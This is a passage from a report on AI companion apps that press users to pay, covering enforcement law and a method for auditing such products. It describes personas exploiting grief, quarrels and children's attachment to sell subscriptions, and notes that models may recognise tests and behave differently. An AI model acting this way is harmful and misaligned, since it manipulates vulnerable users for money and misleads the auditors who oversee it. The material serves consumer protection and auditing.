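Unlike Section 5, many state consumer acts let the attorney general seek penalties for a first violation, and most let consumers sue. Washington's companion law, HB 2225, relies on the state's consumer act for enforcement. The law firm Hunton (2026) notes that both the attorney general and private plaintiffs can enforce HB 2225, and that most privacy laws do not allow private suits.

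To sue under Washington's consumer protection act, a private plaintiff must show an injury to "business or property", so a child's distress is not enough. The clause on spending is unusually suited to private suits because a parent can prove the injury with a receipt. A court may triple the damages up to a cap, but the total is still very small for a purchase such as a scarf. A parent would sue only because an operator that loses also pays the parent's legal fees, or as part of a class action.

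Class actions can be difficult to bring because many companies' terms of service require customers to arbitrate individually, and American courts usually enforce such terms against adults. Children can generally cancel contracts they made as minors, and Garcia did this on her son's behalf. A court can judge all the claims together if the operator sent every departing customer the same script, but if a model wrote each customer a different plea, the operator will argue that each needs a separate trial. The customers' best reply is to base the claim on something they all share, such as the instruction to plead or the training method.

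In Europe, consumer groups can bring collective actions, and authorities can fine companies for a first violation. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, cover medically recognised psychological harm but not purely financial loss. A user could claim under them if a companion made them ill, but the widow could not recover the price of Premium this way.

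### Enforcement in December 2026

Neither the FTC nor any state seems to have brought a public case over a companion that asks for money. The FTC began a study of companion chatbots in September 2025 but has not yet published a report. That isn't unusually slow, since its similar study of social media companies took almost four years, from the orders for information in December 2020 to the report in September 2024.

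The FTC is also conducting a wider investigation of AI companies, which CBS News reported on 30 September 2026 in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* and again in October in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The investigation relies on the FTC's consumer protection powers but concerns the safety of general-purpose models, so we may learn little from it about Mia or Theo.

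In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general urged more than a dozen technology companies to adopt stronger safeguards against sycophantic and delusional outputs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Kentucky sued Character Technologies a month later. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) suggests that other states may copy Kentucky's approach, which treats the product's human-like design and weak safeguards as violations of consumer protection and privacy law. A state could adapt that approach to users' spending on AI companions without a new statute.

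In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the FTC to explain when federal deception law overrides state laws that require AI systems to alter truthful outputs. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade judges. The order also proposes a federal law that would override state AI rules but exempt those on child safety. A state child safety law that covers Pip's scarf is therefore less exposed to federal pressure than a future state law protecting adults would be. General consumer acts are even less exposed because they were not written for AI.

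Character.AI's bankruptcy raises the question of who answers for a persona's promises when the operator changes. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes a therapist character that told testers, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." State attorneys general cited those words in a court filing about the sale of the company's assets, which include users' conversations. They also say the company promised users it would never sell their data, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia have joined the opposition, according to *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella).

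Buyers in a bankruptcy sale usually take the assets free of most old claims. If the court approves the sale on those terms, anyone who wants money for what a persona said before the sale will probably have to claim it from the bankrupt company, alongside its other creditors. The buyer would answer for what the personas say after the sale. Bankruptcy generally doesn't stop a state from pursuing a consumer protection case like Kentucky's, but it does stop the state from collecting any money it wins outside the bankruptcy process.

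## How to audit a companion product for purchase appeals

An authority that sues over a companion's requests for money will need evidence of how often the companion asks, whether it asks more often when customers are upset, and whether anyone paid as a result. A screenshot of a companion asking a widow to renew her subscription can prove only that it asked once. An auditor can learn a good deal about when and how often it asks by running planned tests on the app, but usually only the operator can see the effect on spending.

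### What to measure

Most of the legal questions depend on something an auditor can count or compare.

| Measure | How to score it | Legal question |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Share of conversations in which the persona asks for money, and appeals per week of use | Persistence |
| Use of the relationship | Share of appeals that give the relationship as a reason to pay | Undue influence; the rules for minors in Washington and California |
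| Timing | Rate after distress, a quarrel or a goodbye, compared with the rate in similar calm conversations | Exploiting a misfortune |
| Disclosure | Share of paid recommendations in which the same message mentions the payment | Hidden advertising |
| Effect on spending | Difference in payments between customers who got the appeal and customers who, by chance, did not | Injury in the US; transactional decisions in the EU |

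The auditor should count ordinary paywalls and accurate answers about prices separately, because neither is persona-driven solicitation. For Leo, the auditor should also note how many free messages the user had left when each quarrel began. If quarrels begin as often with 45 messages left as with five, they probably aren't timed to sell more.

An auditor needs a separate test for whether a persona's claim is true. To check Theo's threat, the auditor could tell him ten facts, let Premium lapse, and ask him about them on the free plan. If he still answers correctly about nine of them, the threat was false. If he gets none right, the operator may have deleted the memories or may only be withholding them, so the auditor should subscribe again and see whether they come back. Finding the same blurred image on several accounts would suggest that the locked photo is a stock picture. Ada's link to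 the drops may contain an affiliate code, which the shop uses to identify whom to pay.

*Selling in the Wild* (2026), a field test of an AI sales agent on commercial websites, uses a stricter check. Its coding rubric compares each claim with the site's own data for that day, so "Only 2 rooms left" is a violation if 14 are available. Outside auditors rarely have such data about a companion product.

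### What existing tests cover

Researchers have already built large tests of manipulative chatbots. They offer useful methods, but nobody in them spends any money.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, March 2025) is now mainly of historical interest. It tested 14 models, all now outdated, with 660 prompts meant to provoke six kinds of behaviour, such as favouring the developer's own products. Language models judged the replies and found dark patterns in 48% of them on average. The rate was 77% for "user retention", which means fostering a false sense of friendship.

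That category does not cover using the friendship to sell something. Each test also consisted of a single prompt and reply, so no relationship could develop. Kran and colleagues acknowledge that confirmshaming may be common in models designed to push subscriptions and that they could not systematically test the private instructions companies give their chatbots.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is much larger and more recent. It used 48,540 simulated conversations of up to six exchanges with ten current models, and each scenario had a teenage and an adult version. Models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the tests for desirable behaviours and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the tests for harmful ones. They did badly on attachment, and avoided encouraging the user to continue or come back in only 1.7%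 of the relevant conversations and avoided pet names in only 13.3%.

None of ImpactBench's 26 component benchmarks is specifically about selling, although a few of its 809 measures might touch on it. A more basic limitation is that the simulated users have no coins, subscription or free messages to lose. ImpactBench also tested the models through an API, the direct connection that software developers use, so the tests didn't include any instructions a companion operator gives its persona to mention Premium.

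*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tests people instead of models. In the study, 150 Americans planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot scripted to use ten dark patterns. For some participants, a cartoon dog barked and showed a warning when software detected a dark pattern. People without help followed the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for those who got warnings they could dismiss. In one decision, half of the people without help chose a hotel that was more expensive and lower rated, compared with 13% of those with dismissible warnings.

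Nobody paid for the hotel, and participants had no prior relationship with the chatbot, which was helping them with a task. Still, one result gives auditors another important reason not to rely on users' complaints. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% never flagged any of the scripted dark patterns.

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) uses about 47,000 turns of real conversations with GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika to estimate how likely each one is to give a particular kind of reply when a user is in a particular vulnerable state. An auditor with similar transcripts could count requests for money as another kind of reply.

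### A protocol

An audit of purchase appeals could go as follows:

1. Choose the main comparison and the number of conversations before testing begins.
2. Create matched groups of test users that differ in one trait.
3. Run the groups at the same hours, in the app itself, for at least five weeks.
4. Record every message, notification and payment screen.
5. Write a coding guide, and have two people code a sample of conversations independently.
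6. Check a language model's coding against theirs, then let it code the rest.
7. Correct the results for the model's known errors.

The order matters. An auditor who tries five measures on three traits makes 15 comparisons. Even if none of the traits made a difference, there would be a roughly even chance that at least one comparison looked statistically significant.

### Test users and their conversations

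Age is the easiest trait to vary. One test user says she is 19 and her counterpart says she is ten. To vary loneliness, one user describes a weekend alone and the other a weekend with friends. A third comparison, between free users and subscribers, is the best outside test of Leo because his quarrels can lead to sales of extra messages only on the free plan. Everything else should stay the same, including the persona, the time of day and the length of the messages. If the lonely user wrote twice as much, she would run out of free messages sooner and see more paywalls for that reason alone.

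Auditors also need separate test users for distressed and calm conversations, because a persona told about a death in the family on Tuesday may still have it in memory on Wednesday, when the user talks about the weather.

Auditors can use software to simulate users. A rigid script soon stops making sense because the companion says something the script doesn't account for, but an unscripted conversation may never reach the situation the auditor wants to test. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues fixed what the simulated user should do at certain points and let it improvise in between. When they repeated the same scenarios, the runs differed in whether they covered the planned points 6.1% of the time, compared with 18.9% without fixed points.

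In a purchase audit, the fixed points would include describing a sleepless night, saying goodbye, closing the payment screen that appears when the test user tries to open a locked picture, and turning off renewal. An auditor could reuse the 60 common ways of saying goodbye that De Freitas and colleagues compiled, which include abbreviations and misspellings. The test user should not bring up money or push the persona to misbehave. ImpactBench's simulated users do push the persona to misbehave, and its researchers warn that the resulting failure rates do not show how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

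Five weeks is long enough to include a monthly renewal and the days after a cancellation, and for the persona to accumulate some details about the user. De Freitas and colleagues started afresh for every test, so their method can't reproduce a persona like Theo, which has been told all about a marriage. Some test users should also make the requested purchases, since the operator may send more appeals to people who have paid.

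Auditors have to run the tests in the app, even though an API is faster and cheaper. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) gave identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both routes. Accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API on average, and copying the chatbots' published or leaked instructions did not reliably close the gap. The study measured knowledge, bias and flattery, not selling, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about companions. But sales instructions are the kind of thing an operator adds to a model after buying access to it, so an API test could miss them. Wang and colleagues switched off memory to make their comparison fair, but a companion audit should leave it on.

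### Recording the evidence

Rauh and colleagues used factory-reset phones and accounts that nobody could trace to a researcher. They logged notifications after 4 and 25 hours without using the app. That schedule would catch Theo's message the morning after the widow turns off renewal, but not one sent a week later, so the phones should stay on until the audit ends.

A continuous screen recording with a visible clock is the best defense against claims that the auditor provoked the persona or left something out. The auditor should also save the chat text, the app's version number, the price in coins and in money, the number of free messages left, and the help pages and terms as they stood that day.

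Auditors need to read whole conversations, because excerpts can hide a problem. In one ImpactBench conversation, a model told a user to turn down a job offer, then admitted it had been too certain when the user challenged it. Someone who read only the last reply would have missed the problem. Similarly, a persona could threaten a customer and then apologise after she had paid.

### Coding the conversations

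The coding guide should define each measure and give examples of what counts and what doesn't. For doubtful messages, such as Pip mentioning his birthday without asking for anything, a good rule is to mark them as possible appeals and report the results both with and without them. Rauh and colleagues improved their guide by having the whole team try it on the same stage of testing, then dropping questions few people used and rewording unclear ones.

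The two coders should not know which group a test user belongs to. In the AI Watchdog study, two coders who had not seen the script agreed on whether a message contained a dark pattern 90.7% of the time. Percent agreement can be misleadingly high when the behaviour is rare. If 5% of conversations contain an appeal, a coder who never marks anything is right 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa is a better measure because it corrects for the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The AI Watchdog coders scored 0.78, which is fairly good.

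When coders disagree about a message, a third person should decide, because in a legal dispute the doubtful messages may be the ones the parties argue about. De Freitas and colleagues instead analysed only the replies on which both coders agreed, which excluded few replies because their coders rarely disagreed.

A language model can then judge the remaining conversations, but the auditor has to check it on conversations from this audit. The AI Watchdog classifier agreed with the script 92% of the time when the researchers chose it, but only about 80% of the time in the experiment. It flagged about a quarter of the messages that were scripted to be harmless, although each human coder found a dark pattern in only 2% of a sample of them. Judges can also be inconsistent. ImpactBench's judge rated 240 conversations three times each and gave the same verdict every time for 82.5% of them. Kran and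 colleagues found signs that a Gemini judge was lenient towards Gemini models on brand bias, so the judge should preferably come from a different developer than the persona's model.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. An auditor runs 400 conversations in which the test user describes something distressing and 400 neutral ones. The judge flags a purchase appeal in 48 of the distressed conversations (12%) and 20 of the neutral ones (5%). The difference is 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 11 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

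The judge makes mistakes, however. Suppose that checks against the human coders show a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it catches 90% of the conversations with an appeal, and a specificity of 97%, meaning that it correctly clears 97% of those without one. It therefore raises a false alarm in 3% of the conversations without an appeal. The share it flags is a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

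flagged share = 0.90 × true share + 0.03 × (1 − true share)

Rearranging this gives:

true share = (flagged share − 0.03) ÷ 0.87

| | After distress | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 400 | 400 |
| Flagged by the judge | 48 (12%) | 20 (5%) |
| Estimated true share | 10.3% | 2.3% |

The correction widens the gap to 8 points. Appeals now look more than four times as common after distress, up from a little over twice, because about 12 of the 20 flags in the neutral conversations were probably false alarms.

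The estimate for neutral conversations is uncertain. If the auditor measured specificity on 200 appeal-free conversations and the judge wrongly flagged six, the true specificity could be from about 94% to 99%. At 94%, the judge would flag 6% of conversations even if the persona never asked for money. It flagged only 5% here, so the true neutral rate could be zero.

A judge that makes more mistakes in one group than in the other is a worse problem. Personas use warmer language with upset users, and a judge might misclassify that warmth as an appeal. If its false-alarm rate were 10% after distress and 3% otherwise, the estimated true rates would be 2.5% and 2.3%, and the gap would almost disappear. The human coders should check a sample from each group separately.

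The confidence interval is also too narrow if the conversations are not independent. Suppose each group had 40 test users with ten conversations each, and some users got a pushier persona than others in all their conversations. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between one user's conversations, 400 conversations carry about as much information as 210 independent ones. The interval then widens to about 2 to 12 points, before allowing for the judge's errors.

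If an audit finds no purchase appeals in 300 independent conversations, the persona could still be making them in close to 1% of its conversations, because a persona with a 1% rate would make none in 300 conversations about one time in 20. In an app with a million conversations a day, a 1% rate means 10,000 conversations with an appeal.

### What outsiders cannot see

Even a perfect set of transcripts leaves out the evidence that would settle the hardest questions about the operator.

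| Hidden evidence | What it could settle | Closest outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions, the text an operator gives the model before each chat | Whether the operator told Theo to mention Premium | Near-identical appeals on many accounts |
| Training rewards | Whether Leo learned to quarrel because quarrels kept people writing or buying | More quarrels as free messages run out, but only on the free plan |
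| A/B tests, in which the operator shows different versions to random groups of users | Whether the operator knew which appeal sold most | Matched accounts that keep getting different offers |
| Revenue by message | Whether an appeal changed spending | Almost none |

A/B tests can also distort an audit's results. Wang and colleagues kept the network and subscription plan the same but could not rule out that the companies had put their accounts in different hidden experiments. Randomly assigning many accounts to each group makes it less likely that one such experiment explains the result.

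Transcripts rarely show what people buy, since someone who decides to buy has little reason to return to the chat and say so. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, examined 67 exchanges in which people asked AI assistants for help with a purchase. The assistant suggested options or sellers in 52 of them, but only 18 contained a later message from the user about the same purchase, and none recorded a purchase being made. The sample is small, commercially selected and coded by a single AI system, so the exact counts don't matter much.

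The operator can measure the effect of Theo's plea with a randomised test. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20,000 customers turn off renewal and a random half get the plea. If 1,100 of those who get it renew, compared with 800 of those who don't, the plea produced about 300 extra renewals, with a 95% interval of about 220 to 380.

### Who can demand the hidden evidence

The FTC can obtain all four kinds of evidence in the table. It can use a civil investigative demand to require a company to produce documents and data, answer written questions and testify about a possible violation. It can also order companies to file special reports, as it did in its 2025 inquiry into AI companions. If a company objects to a demand, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce it.

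An FTC demand for "every test since January 2024 that measured purchases or renewals" is harder to evade than one for "documents about manipulation" because it names particular records. If the company never tested its appeals, the FTC could still ask for logs of who received which message and who paid. The logs would be weaker evidence, because the company may have sent the appeals to the customers who were most likely to return anyway.

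The EU's 2017 regulation on cooperation between consumer authorities lets them make test purchases, under a cover identity if necessary. An official could open an account as a widow, pay for Premium, turn off renewal and wait for Theo's message. Authorities can also demand documents and data and trace payments, which would help uncover Ada's commission. The regulation applies to infringements that cross national borders, as those of an app sold throughout the EU normally would.

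Researchers' rights are much weaker. Article 40 of the DSA lets approved independent researchers request internal data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, for research on systemic risks. Those risks include harm to consumer protection, so purchase appeals could qualify. But Character.AI and most other companion apps are far too small to be covered. A companion inside a large social network might be covered, though the network could ask the regulator to narrow a request that would expose trade secrets. It would probably claim that its training rewards are trade secrets.

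An ordinary customer in the EU can learn a little more by asking the operator for her personal data under the GDPR. The reply may show what Theo's operator stored about her marriage and whether it kept those memories after Premium ended.

### Changing models, recognised tests and terms of service

An operator can replace its model or change the model's instructions overnight. If an auditor tested the distressed users in March and the neutral ones in April, an update could explain the whole difference between the groups. Wang and colleagues avoided this by preparing all the sessions first and then sending every prompt within seconds of each other. A companion audit that lasts weeks can't match that timing, but it can test both groups at the same hours and repeat one standard conversation every day to detect sudden changes. The results describe the app only on the test dates, and an operator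 that has since changed its persona will likely argue that they no longer apply.

The model may also recognise that it is being tested. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues could not tell how often this happened in ImpactBench. They note that recognising a test might lead a model to behave better, or to misbehave because it treats misbehaviour as what the researchers want to see. Adding typing errors to make the simulated users seem more human made no clear difference to the number of failures. A better check is to have people play some of the test users and see whether the rate of appeals changes.

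Operators could spot test accounts, for example by noticing new phones that share a network. Uber once used a tool that showed a fake version of its app to officials it suspected of investigating it. An auditor can reduce this risk by using ordinary phones in different homes.

Many companies' terms of service forbid automated use, multiple accounts or false ages. In the United States, a federal court ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) that researchers who merely break a website's terms to test it for discrimination do not commit a crime under the main computer-hacking law. But an operator can still close researchers' accounts or sue them for breach of contract. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers studying political advertising on its platform. Legislators could remove much of this risk by making such terms unenforceable against good-faith audits.

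### Real people

An auditor should not expose lonely or bereaved customers to sales pressure just to measure its effect, even though they would be the most realistic test users. However, *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that simulated users cannot fully reveal many harms, because those harms depend on a user's own history and interpretation. It also warns that personalising audits more deeply could burden marginalised people with extra work and lost privacy.

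A reasonable compromise is to ask customers to donate conversations and receipts they already have. Customers must be able to withdraw, and the auditor should remove details about their families and friends, who never agreed to take part. People who feel cheated may be more likely to volunteer, so donated conversations are better for finding new kinds of appeal than for estimating how common each kind is.

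An adult should play the scripted ten-year-old and stop at the first sexual message, because in many countries a sexual image of an apparent child is illegal even if software made it. Scripts about grief should not mention suicide, because that could trigger an emergency response for somebody who doesn't exist. Rauh and colleagues found that Linky users also get messages from what appear to be other people, so a test user should not answer those messages.

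An experiment on spending needs real customers, but it doesn't have to put more pressure on any of them. If the operator already sends Theo's plea to everyone who turns off renewal, the experiment only requires withholding it from half of them.
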